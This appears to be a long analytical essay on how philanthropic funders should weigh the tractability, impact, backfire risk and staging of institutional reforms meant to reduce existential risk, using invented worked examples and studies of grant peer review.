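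A successful institution might end the dangerous period. If the perils would otherwise last five centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, ending them a century sooner would be worth about 82*v*, ten times as much as the 10% cut. But a funder would need some evidence that a particular treaty could do this, and Thorstad doubts that feasible reforms could make governments patient enough. He also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the perils, because it raises too many separate questions for one paper.

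Even a small probability that Sagan was right can dominate the calculation. A 1% chance of the most favourable case in the table would be worth 1.6*v*, sixteen times the value in the simple model. So a funder who wants to avoid Thorstad's conclusion may be relying on another small probability with little evidence behind it.

### Improving the future as well as protecting it

In all these models, the goal is survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that how good the future is if humanity survives may matter as much. It argues against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

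The paper divides the benefit of an action into two parts:

> existential impact = change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future if nothing else changes
>
> trajectory impact = new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in the value of the surviving future

Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century, and a strong world government would eliminate that risk. The government would also be more authoritarian and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the entire future 5% worse. If a surviving future is worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, although the world would lose 4 overall. The trade would be worth making only if the extinction risk were above 5%.

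Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. In defence of this view, Bostrom suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all develop towards the ideal. The Forethought paper argues against this that a permanent dictator could want almost anything, and that future people might fail to discover what is right or not care about it. Another defence is that value has a ceiling which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. The paper argues that this is also inadequate, partly because a funder should be unsure which theory of value is correct.

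Trajectory impact can be large only if the change lasts. The paper argues that some arrangements could become more or less permanent this century, especially through advanced AI or a world government. Its suggestions include sharing power widely in the institutions that govern AI, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and requiring major treaties to expire unless their members renew them.

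David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, objects that nobody knows how to steer a civilisation for centuries. The main extinction risks are fairly well known, and people have some ideas for reducing them. But the possible futures after survival are endless, and a reform that improves some of them could easily make others worse. A commenter replied that some historical changes did improve the future, such as the abolition of slavery and the ban on poison gas. But most supporters of these changes were fighting for a concrete law or norm in their own time, so these cases are better evidence for reforms with clear benefits now than for attempts to design the distant future.

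A funder can use arithmetic to compare improving the future with making survival more likely. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, making every surviving future 1% better is worth as much as raising that chance by 0.8 percentage points. Manheim objects that nobody can say which reform would produce the 1% improvement, or whether it would last.

Derek Shiller, another commenter, expected technology to make it easier to design institutions that perpetuate themselves. That would make lasting improvements more tractable, and could help a treaty against engineered pandemics endure. But durability is valuable only if the institution is good. A renewal clause makes it easier for a future government to drop a treaty that has turned out badly, but also one that is still preventing a catastrophe.

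## Does screening for tractability favour low-impact proposals?

A funder can adjust its estimates only for proposals it is still considering, and many are rejected much earlier because somebody decides they could never happen. Critics suspect that this early screening removes the most important proposals and leaves only low-leverage ones.

That criticism doesn't apply to a funder who follows the formula for a grant's value, which multiplies the chance of adoption by the fall in risk. A reform that is hard to get adopted can still rank highest if it would reduce risk enough. The bias appears when a funder considers only one of these factors or combines them in some other way.

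### Three uses for $10 million

A hypothetical foundation is considering three proposals that would each cost its full budget of $10 million. Proposal A is an international emergency exercise, B is a national body that oversees dangerous research, and C is a treaty with inspections. The numbers are invented, and all the changes are in percentage points.

| Proposal | Rise in chance of adoption | Fall in existential risk if adopted | Expected fall in risk |
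|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency exercise | 50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| B: national oversight body | 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| C: verified treaty | 0.2 | 2 | 0.004 |

C is worth twice as much as B and eight times as much as A, although it will almost certainly fail. For example, if the grant raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 1.2%, there is still a 98.8% chance of no treaty.

Suppose the foundation's staff score each proposal from 1 to 5 for tractability and for impact, then add the scores. A gets 5 and 1, B gets 3 and 3, and C gets 1 and 5. All three total 6, and a cautious board might break the tie by choosing A, the proposal most likely to succeed.

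The scores hide the difference by compressing it. C's impact is 2,000 times A's, and A's tractability is 250 times C's, but each gap is four steps on the scale. One step therefore represents an average factor of 6.7 for impact and 4 for tractability, yet the total counts them equally.

Letting assessors combine the scores using their own judgement doesn't solve this. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewers rate a research proposal on five dimensions and then give it an overall score without a formula. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, argues that this mixes up risk and return, and has registered a field experiment to test whether other ways of scoring would reveal that reviewers are averse to risk.

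A minimum feasibility of 5% would exclude C before anyone had estimated its impact. It would also let through a reform that was going to pass anyway. The best argument for a minimum is that estimates of very small chances may be worthless, but guesses about impact are often just as unreliable, and a feasibility minimum doesn't make them more reliable.

Asking for measurable results within the grant period favours A. By the end of a three-year grant, the exercise could have produced a list of participants and a report on the weaknesses they found. Work on the oversight body might have produced a draft bill, and work on the treaty might have produced only meetings. No one could show that any of the three had reduced existential risk, so the foundation would be comparing evidence of activity.

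In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky said he would prefer a project with only a high likelihood of success to one with only a large upside. This preference is a reasonable way to avoid being fooled, but a funder who applied it to every grant would choose A over the treaty (C), however large the treaty's benefit.

### When the treaty should lose

If the $10 million raises the treaty's chance of adoption by only 0.02 points, C's expected benefit falls to 0.0004 points and it ranks last. C ranks first if the rise is more than 0.1 points and last if it is less than 0.025. A fourfold error in estimating the rise can therefore move C from first to last, and the estimate will often come from people seeking the money.

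A funder who picked the proposal with the greatest potential impact would choose C in both cases, and would be wrong in the second. Like screening for feasibility, this approach makes the mistake of considering only one of the two factors.

If the foundation thinks rises of 0.2 and 0.02 points are equally likely, it should use the average, 0.11. C then has an expected benefit of 0.0022 points, slightly more than B. But nearly all of that benefit comes from the optimistic figure, and shrinking uncertain estimates would probably put B ahead.

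### Why easy, high-impact proposals are scarce

Governments and other funders have usually taken the best easy opportunities already, so the easy reforms that remain tend to achieve less than the hard ones. A funder who screens for feasibility is therefore likely to be left with few high-impact proposals.

Suppose there were once 100 easy reforms with a high impact, 100 easy ones with a low impact, and the same numbers of hard ones. Governments then adopted 90 of the easy, high-impact reforms and none of the others. Only 10 of the 110 remaining easy reforms, or 9%, have a high impact, compared with half of the hard ones. Keeping only the easy reforms would now leave almost entirely low-impact ones, even though ease and impact were unrelated at the start.

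This argument assumes that somebody else was looking for the same benefits, which is often untrue of existential risk. Governments tend to leave the work to one another, so a cheap and useful measure can go unused for years.

New technologies also create opportunities that nobody has had time to take. Governments can probably restrict a weapon more easily before armies depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the Human Genome Project as an example of a project with both a high chance of success and a high expected value. Earlier advances in sequencing had made it very likely to work, and people already expected the results to matter.

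Karnofsky suggested looking for projects in the "valley of death", where an approach has shown promise on a small scale but needs more testing before it can spread. He wasn't sure whether other funders overlooked these projects. An institutional equivalent might be an inspection method that works in one country's laboratories but isn't yet part of any treaty.

Anyone who finds a reform that looks both easy and important should ask why it hasn't happened. The opportunity may be real if the reform concerns a technology that is two years old, or if the benefits go mostly to other countries. But if well-informed people have considered the reform and rejected it, it may be harder or less useful than it looks.

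### What happens to novel research proposals

It is hard to know which rejected institutional reforms would have mattered, because nobody tried them. There is better evidence from research funding, where scientists have studied how reviewers treat unusual proposals and what becomes of unusual work.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers reviewed 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150 on hormone-related diseases, and scored them from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients, care or research. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals.

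The experimenters measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposal's expected score was 2.67 points lower than the least novel one's. The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of this penalty, and at low levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017) similarly argues that organisations prefer to fund projects with an intermediate amount of novelty.

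The novelty penalty is uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, so they had to adjust for the author's record, the topic and how the proposal was written. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 assessments. Without adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. They also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

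If the penalty is real, doubts about feasibility may not be the main cause. The reviewers were told to judge impact, and according to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of an earlier version of the study, lower perceived feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty. A funder who tells assessors to focus on impact may therefore still get low scores for unfamiliar ideas.

Reviewers can misjudge importance. According to Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience*, three leading vaccine researchers applied in 2017 for a grant to work on a vaccine against all coronaviruses, and reviewers turned them down because the proposal's significance "may not be high". This is a single case picked with hindsight, but a coronavirus killed millions of people within the next few years.

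The experiment also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, and because assignment was random, this is good evidence that closeness caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's faults. If arms-control specialists score the treaty while generalists score the exercise, the treaty could lose a point for this reason alone.

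### Why short deadlines hide successes

In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) looked at what happened to unusual research after publication. Their data set had 1,056,936 entries for articles published in 2001. They called an article novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together, and highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field by this measure.

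After 14 years, highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field. That raises the chance from about 1% to 1.4%, so the great majority still fell outside that group. Citation counts for highly novel articles also varied 15% more, which is consistent with novel work being riskier.

In the first three years, however, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and then grew. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. Many standard measures count citations after two or three years, so a funder who relied on them would have concluded that novelty was a disadvantage.

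Citations measure attention rather than value, and the data omit projects that never led to a publication. But the delay is a reason not to judge every grant after three years.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied whether more patient funding produces different results. They compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Institute funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time, and gives those it drops two more years of support. NIH grants typically last three to five years and pay for a defined project.

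After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the Institute's support led to 39% more publications and nearly twice as many in the most cited 1%. It also led to more failures, with the Institute's scientists publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work. The two groups' output looked much the same for about three years after the appointments, and a clear gap opened only after four or five.

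The Institute did not choose its scientists at random, and its committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to do important work. It also gave them generous budgets. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers, so a foundation with a fixed sum couldn't count on getting more for its money by copying the scheme.

Azoulay and colleagues describe how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. Reviewers advised him to drop the third because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put most of his effort into it anyway, and it led to a Nobel Prize in 2007. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice. Nobody knows how many other scientists ignored similar advice and lost their funding.

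A more recent study by Azoulay and Greenblatt separates risk from novelty. They examined 103,164 funding periods for the NIH's main type of research grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work and whether the results were extreme. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points below those of the safest tenth, depending on the measure. The gap was larger for new investigators.

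But novel research was more likely to be renewed, which seems to conflict with the earlier experiment. The two studies differ in several ways. For example, the NIH data cover only projects that had already won a first grant, while the experiment covered first-stage ideas from anyone who applied.

Some penalty for risk may also be sensible, since scientists can be overconfident about their own projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect the penalty is too large, partly because later patents cited the riskier renewed grants more often than the safer ones. Their data are observational, so they cannot show that risk itself caused the lower renewal rates.

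### From laboratories to legislatures

The findings about reviewers probably apply to institutional proposals better than the findings about results do. People who assess a treaty also have to judge an unfamiliar idea from a short document, and they may mark it down for reasons unrelated to its merits. A deadline that comes too early to show a slow scientific success could easily come too early to show a slow political one, such as the ban on blinding lasers.

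However, a novel reform isn't necessarily a high-impact one. Age-weighted voting is novel but may achieve very little, while a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons is an old idea that could achieve a great deal. A bias against novelty would count against age-weighted voting but might not affect the treaty.

Patient funding may also achieve less in politics than in science. A scientist with time and freedom can run a better experiment and publish the result, but a campaigner with the same advantages still needs the consent of governments that may have good reasons to refuse. Long grants therefore seem better suited to developing inspection methods or drafting treaties than to winning votes. Failed experiments also often help other scientists, whereas a failed campaign may teach later campaigners little if nobody can tell why it lost.

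A science funder can look back after 14 years and see which papers were hits. Nobody will be able to do this for existential risk, so a funder of institutional strategies could favour low-leverage options for decades without finding out.

### Remedies and what they cost

Estimating impact before feasibility stops assessors from dismissing a proposal without considering what it would achieve. It can also save work. Even if the grant took the exercise from impossible to certain, A would lower existential risk by only 0.001 points, half of B's expected benefit. Once the foundation has a figure for B, it can therefore reject A without studying the politics.

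The drawback is that impact usually takes longer to estimate than tractability. Estimating the impact of 107 ideas at two days each would take one person about ten months, while someone who knows a parliament well might rule out a hopeless bill in minutes. A compromise is to estimate every proposal's impact to the nearest factor of ten and leave the details until later.

Multiplying helps only if the numbers are proportional to the quantities they represent. Multiplying the 1-to-5 scores gives 5 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, which still ties the treaty with the exercise. The foundation should instead multiply the estimated percentages, or add scores on a scale where each extra point represents a tenfold increase. Adding those scores is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so either method ranks the three proposals correctly.

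The disadvantage of multiplying is that it also preserves large errors. If an analyst overstates the treaty's impact by a factor of ten, C's estimated value also rises tenfold. The same error wouldn't change C's score on the 1-to-5 scale, because C already had the top score for impact. A funder who multiplies estimates therefore has more need to shrink uncertain ones than a funder who adds scores.

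Reserving places for high-impact proposals protects them from an early cut, much as the Global Priorities Project protected two categories in 2017. A foundation with room for 20 detailed studies might keep four places for the proposals with the greatest potential impact, however unlikely they look. This excludes four proposals that scored better overall, and campaigners may exaggerate the impact of their proposals to win a place. A place should guarantee only a study, not a grant, so that a bad choice wastes a few weeks of staff time instead of $10 million.

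The easiest remedy is to require every applicant to state what full success would change. For the exercise, the applicant might write, "Officials from 20 countries would know whom to call in a pandemic, and existential risk would fall by 0.001 percentage points." The statement takes a few minutes to write and makes a low-leverage option easy to recognise.

Such a statement can undervalue a project whose main benefit is indirect. If the exercise also raised the treaty's chance of adoption by 0.1 points, it would reduce risk by another 0.002 points. The grant makes the exercise 50 points more likely, so the grant's expected benefit would triple from 0.0005 to 0.0015 points. Supporters of almost any modest project can claim this kind of benefit, so the foundation should ask which obstacle to the treaty the exercise would remove and which governments it would help to persuade.

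## Reforms that could do harm, and who should decide on them

A foundation that backs an institutional reform can lose only its grant, but the reform might raise existential risk for everybody. Funders justify taking many risks by comparing their grants to venture capital, where an investor who puts $1 million into a start-up can lose only that $1 million, even if the company poisons a river. The comparison leaves out the harm to other people.

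Capping the loss makes risky projects look better than they are. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $10 million of good or $10 million of harm, so its average value is zero. An investor who collects the gain but can lose only a $1 million stake would expect to make $4.5 million. If the possible good and harm were $100 million each, the investor would expect to make $49.5 million, while the average value to the world would still be zero. A funder who looks for the largest possible upside and counts every failure as zero will be drawn to this kind of project.

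Making many grants doesn't solve the problem of reforms that could do harm. Fifty grants with a 10% chance of success each are almost certain to include a success, but if each also has a 2% chance of backfiring, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If a success lowers existential risk by one in a million and a backfire raises it by five in a million, the expected benefit of all fifty is zero.

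Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that climate scientists count the response to a danger as part of the risk, along with the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. They think research on existential risk mostly ignores this.

### How reforms backfire

A weak office can do harm by giving other people an excuse to stop working on a problem. Suppose ten ministries each have one official who works on catastrophic risks. The government then sets up a central office with four staff and no power over the ministries, and the ministries move their officials to other jobs. The country now has four people on the problem instead of ten. Something similar could happen in the EU if its health and technology commissioners came to see the distant future as the job of the commissioner for intergenerational fairness. There is no evidence that they have, and an energetic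 commissioner might lead them to do more.

Geoengineering raises a similar worry, because it could reduce the danger from climate change but make a war or pandemic much worse. If governments expect to be able to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, they may cut emissions more slowly. The Global Priorities Project explained that governments would then need a thicker layer of particles in the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic interrupted maintenance of the layer for more than a few months, the planet would warm very quickly.

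Publicity can also backfire, and nobody can take it back. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged much of a fortune once valued at $29 billion to reducing existential risk. Criticism of the movement grew after his downfall in late 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud. *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss's study of lawyers and other advocates in the field, describes a common media story that such work distracts from present suffering and serves the fantasies of billionaires. Bliss considers this picture deeply inaccurate, but it was applied even to people who had nothing to do with the fraud. Published technical information, such as the smallpox genome, is just as hard to withdraw, and a campaign that describes a dangerous technique to get it banned may teach somebody how to use it.

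A treaty can worsen the rivalry it was meant to calm. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships, with Japan allowed three tons for every five allowed to each of the others. Japanese nationalists resented the lower limit and used it against the politicians who had accepted it, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Japan's expansion had other causes, and without the treaty a naval race might have started sooner. But a funder who counts only the ships the treaty prevented, and ignores the resentment it caused, will overestimate what it achieved.

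The danger is greater when a treaty allows the use of force. Cremer and Kemp criticise an early paper in which Bostrom argued that a country's decision to develop an uncontrolled, extinction-level technology would have to count as aggression and could justify a pre-emptive attack. MIRI's draft AI treaty would also permit attacks on facilities as a last resort. Such a rule might deter a government from cheating, but it also gives that government a reason to hide its work and defend it.

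Strong global enforcement could make a lasting tyranny easier to establish. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials can send police or drones to stop an attack. His defenders can say he was exploring what an extreme technology would require, not recommending the system today. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published the idea in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and then promoted it to a wide audience.

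Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is what governments have done in past emergencies. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nuclear weapons gave the president alone the power to start a nuclear war, and led to official secrecy that may have done little to stop the weapons from spreading. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That could be because governments use these powers when they are already coping badly.

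A permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so a funder has to subtract the risk of creating one from a reform's benefit. Suppose an enforcement agency would lower the risk of extinction by two percentage points over a century. If there is a 0.02% chance each year that somebody captures the agency and uses it to set up a permanent tyranny, the chance over the century is also about 2%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the whole benefit disappears. At 0.002% a year, nine-tenths of the benefit would remain, but nobody can estimate the yearly chance precisely enough to distinguish 0.02% from 0.002%.

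Governments may be able to control some technologies without watching everyone. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp think it has discouraged further research. This may have been an easy case, since changing the weather was probably never a very useful weapon.

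### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning funders will disagree about which of these risks are worth taking, and often any one funder can go ahead alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If each of ten funders independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 65%. With three funders the chance is 27%, and with fifty it is more than 99%.

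This can happen even when no funder is selfish or careless. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic funder likes it, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. This is a version of the optimiser's curse in which the error comes from having many judges of one project instead of one judge of many projects.

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which a funder in this position should be less willing to act alone than its own judgement suggests. They described three ways to apply it. Funders can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. A funder can also lower its own estimate after considering what the others might have noticed, since its decision matters only if they have all said no. Or it can defer to the group even when it still disagrees.

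Each of these will also block some good projects. Suppose an unusual but excellent proposal has a 30% chance of convincing each funder. The table compares this proposal with the harmful project under different rules for how many of the ten funders must agree.

| Funders who must agree | Chance the harmful project goes ahead | Chance the good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 97% |
| Two | 26% | 85% |
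| Three | 7% | 62% |
| Six (a majority) | 0.01% | 5% |

If harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, requiring a second funder is worthwhile here unless the beneficial project would do more than about three times as much good as the harmful one would do harm. Raising the requirement from three funders to a majority is worthwhile only if the harm is more than eight times as large as the good. A majority rule could therefore make sense for a campaign that might start an arms race, but it would be a poor way to choose research fellowships.

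The second funder has to make its own assessment, because trusting the first funder's judgment adds no protection. Silence from nine foundations is also hard to interpret, because they may have studied the proposal and found a flaw, or they may never have heard of it. If foundations all treat one another's silence as a warning, none of them will fund anything new.

### A small field choosing for everyone

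The calculation assumes that funders make their mistakes independently. If they all think alike and make the same mistakes, the chance that anyone approves the harmful project is only 10%. But if one funder approves it, all ten will, so a vote among them would not stop it.

Cremer and Kemp argue that existential risk research is in roughly this position. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few very rich people. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million for work on risks from AI, though not all of the AI money was for work on existential risk.

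Their deeper objection is to the values of what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that total wellbeing should be as high as possible, and that the distant future matters most. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include a world in which people lived sustainably and equally for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to reject this, but they have only limited survey evidence of public opinion and acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be right.

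These values can affect which reforms look feasible. Cremer and Kemp observe that researchers are often willing to stop dangerous biological experiments but call it unrealistic to stop AI development. They suspect the difference partly reflects what people want, because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future and those experiments are not. If they are right, a low feasibility score may sometimes reflect a moral preference rather than a practical judgment. The criticism is somewhat weaker than it was in 2021, because MIRI and others have since drafted treaties to halt the most advanced AI work.

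Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of what could cause extinction from the question of which futures are worth having, to state their assumptions openly, and to welcome people with other values and methods. Proposed policies would go to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens for approval. They give three reasons: everyone has a stake in the outcome, varied groups make better decisions, and voters will refuse to sacrifice themselves for a speculative gain.

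The evidence that involving a wider range of people leads to better decisions is mixed. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a mathematical model in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a more uniform group of individually better ones. But the model assumes that the solvers can tell when one answer is better than another, which is rarely possible with existential risk. Cremer and Kemp also cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, which have recommended far-reaching policies. These assemblies show that ordinary people will take a long-term danger seriously, but not that their choices were better than the experts'.

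Supporters of the present approach can reply that wide consultation is slow. A year-long assembly could finish after the chance to change a policy has passed, and it would make no sense to hold one over a $50,000 grant. Wide consultation might also filter out unusual ideas, as expert reviewers seem to do with very novel research proposals. Cremer and Kemp mention a common complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They count public caution as a safeguard, but it could also block a technology that makes people safer.

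Democracy doesn't reliably prevent the abuses that worry Cremer and Kemp. The Patriot Act and the US president's nuclear powers both came from an elected government. Most institutional reforms also already need some public consent, because a legislature has to pass them even if a foundation pays for the campaign. This safeguard is weaker for publicity and research, which don't need a vote, and for national laws whose risks fall mostly on foreigners.

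Requiring approval for every grant would therefore be excessive, but the objection is strong for measures that are hard to reverse and affect people who had no say. A foundation that wants to promote global surveillance has much more reason to consult widely than one that wants to pay for a pandemic exercise. Cremer and Kemp do not compare the techno-utopian approach with any alternative, so they cannot show that a more democratic field would have chosen better strategies.

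### Lawyers for future generations

Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied how people in this field choose. He interviewed 53 legal and political advocates over three years. He also observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project over five months in 2021 and 2022. Students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded the non-profit in 2020.

He calls their approach the "priorities methodology". These advocates started by asking where they could do the most good, whereas most campaigning lawyers start with a cause or community they care about. They compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, then worked backwards from a distant goal to the steps it would require. For each possible project, they asked what would happen without their involvement. For example, they debated at length whether commenting on the UN's Declaration on Future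 Generations was worth the staff time.

The framework led the Legal Priorities Project to change course. The group first concentrated on engineered pandemics, partly because lawsuits might help against unsafe laboratories. It considered AI important and neglected but less tractable, and moved towards it when new legal and political opportunities appeared. This is how the framework should work, but it also meant that the group put less effort into AI beforehand, when preparation might have been most useful.

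Bliss found a conflict between serving future people and answering to living ones. Future people cannot instruct a lawyer or complain about one. Some advocates thought that following present opinion would be almost irresponsible, because people tend to ignore unlikely disasters and distant generations. Most advocates also felt accountable to people alive today, and some feared that a duty owed only to future people would leave them free to do whatever they liked.

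The advocates were also unsure whether to build a broader movement. Mass movements usually depend on strong emotion, a shared identity and a clear opponent. These advocates valued doubt and disagreement, and worried that a popular campaign would politicise the issue. Yet they knew that white men and richer countries were over-represented in the community, and that some diplomats from poorer countries distrusted its proposals. One member taught an eleven-week course to about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some at first found concern for the distant future almost ridiculous, but in a survey at the end the group rated it the most important cause. The teacher ran the survey himself, so the students may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

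Bliss was struck that the group criticised its own ideas more freely than the academics he knew. This is evidence against the view that the group is insular, although people can argue constantly and still share the same basic assumptions. The advocates also told him that they often played down their uncertainty to policymakers, who disliked hearing about it. A minister may therefore approve a risky reform without hearing the doubts that its supporters discuss among themselves.

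Bliss became a regular participant in the group's strategy discussions and broadly agrees with its aims. He says his good relationship with its members probably coloured some of his interpretations. His study is good evidence of how they reason and what worries them, but it cannot show whether their method picks better strategies than another method would.

### Slow institutional weakness

People who share a method may also overlook the same dangers. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) that researchers give too much attention to dramatic hazards, such as a supervolcano or a hostile AI, and too little to the slow weakening of the institutions that would have to cope with them. They thought this focus could even leave humanity more vulnerable.

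Cremer and Kemp make a similar point about volcanoes. A moderate eruption could be catastrophic if it hit vulnerable infrastructure and one failure led to another. A researcher who studies only eruptions big enough to threaten humanity directly would miss this risk.

Suppose five separate hazards each have a 2% chance of occurring this century, and institutions have a 10% chance of failing to contain each one that occurs. The total risk of catastrophe is about 1%. A treaty that halved the chance of one hazard would lower the total by 0.1 percentage points, as would a general improvement that cut the chance of failure from 10% to 9%. But if securing the treaty damaged trust in government enough to raise the chance of failure to 11%, the total risk would be 0.99%, eliminating nearly all the treaty's benefit.

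As evidence of neglect, Cremer and Kemp noted in 2021 that Liu and colleagues' paper had 24 citations, while two of Bostrom's papers on existential risk had 1,046 between them. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Bostrom's papers were five and sixteen years older. Many people outside the field work on courts, health services and honest government without calling it existential risk reduction, so an extra dollar may add little. Advocates of almost any reform could also claim that it strengthens institutions. A funder who takes the argument seriously still has to say which weakness would turn a survivable disaster into an existential one, and how a particular grant would repair it.

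## Testing strategies in stages and dividing money between them

Even after a funder has compared the benefits, harms and chances of success of two reforms, the choice may still depend on one number nobody knows. The funder can commit the money on its best guess, pay to find out more, or split the money between the two reforms. Which option is best depends on what better information would cost, how long it would take to get, and whether half a grant would achieve half as much as a full one.

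### What better information is worth

In the earlier example of a foundation with $10 million, Proposal B (a national body overseeing dangerous research) would lower existential risk by an expected 0.002 percentage points. Proposal C (a treaty with inspections) would lower the risk by 2 points if adopted, but nobody knows how much the money would help to get it adopted. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 40% chance that its grant would raise the chance of adoption by 0.2 points, and a 60% chance that it would add only 0.02. C's expected cut in risk, in percentage points, is then:

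> 0.4 × 0.004 + 0.6 × 0.0004 = 0.00184

This is just below B's figure, so a foundation that has to choose today should fund B. If it could learn the truth first, it would fund the treaty in the good case and B in the bad one:

> 0.4 × 0.004 + 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0028

If results scale with money, the foundation could spend up to 29% of its budget, or $2.9 million, on finding out and still do at least as well as funding B immediately, because 71% of 0.0028 is about 0.002. This limit is high for research before a grant because the two proposals are nearly tied and the treaty's good case is ten times as valuable as its bad one. If even the good case were worth less than B, the answer couldn't change the decision and would be worth nothing.

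Real studies can be wrong, so the table shows what a study is worth depending on how accurately it identifies whether the true case is good or bad.

| Accuracy of the study | Expected cut in risk after the study (points) | Most the study is worth, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00280 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.00245 | 18% |
| 60% | 0.00210 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.00200 | 0% |

If the study is 80% accurate, a favourable result raises the chance of the good case from 40% to 73%, which is enough to justify switching to the treaty. If its accuracy is below about 55%, the foundation would fund B whatever the study found, so it shouldn't pay for the study.

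Delay lowers the study's value further. If both proposals become 10% less valuable each year, a two-year study with 80% accuracy leaves an expected cut of 0.00198 points, slightly worse than funding B today even if the study is free. If B stays available and only the treaty might become impossible, waiting loses much less value, because the foundation would otherwise have funded B anyway.

No study can measure a rise of 0.2 points directly, so the accuracy figure is another guess. Researchers can only look for signs that are more likely in the good case, such as a government that wants to propose the treaty.

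### Funding a treaty in stages

The foundation can look for these signs by funding the treaty campaign in stages. The costs and probabilities below are invented.

| Stage | Cost | Chance of passing | Result that should end the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal draft | $100,000 | 70% | Lawyers can't define the banned work without also banning ordinary vaccine research |
| Expert criticism | $150,000 | 60% | Critics find a cheap way to cheat, and the drafters can't fix it within six months |
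| Government sponsor | $750,000 | 30% | No government agrees to propose the text by a fixed date |
| Pilot inspections | $2 million | 50% | Inspectors miss more than an agreed share of test violations, or a host government refuses them access |

The remaining $7 million would pay for the full campaign. The proposal has a 6% chance of getting that far, so the foundation would spend about $1.2 million on average. For the price of one full campaign, it could start about eight such projects, though it would need more money if several did well.

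The foundation can also use the comparison with B to decide when to stop. Suppose critics show that countries could evade half the inspections, which halves the treaty's impact to 1 point. Even the optimistic rise of 0.2 points would then cut risk by only 0.002 points, no better than B, so the foundation should stop.

It helps to start with the step that has the highest chance per dollar of ending the project. If $20,000 of private conversations with officials had a 40% chance of showing that the treaty was hopeless, those conversations should come before the legal draft. The foundation should also write the stopping rules before it pays for a stage, and ask somebody outside the project to apply them, because people inside it can easily mistake a minister's polite interest for sponsorship.

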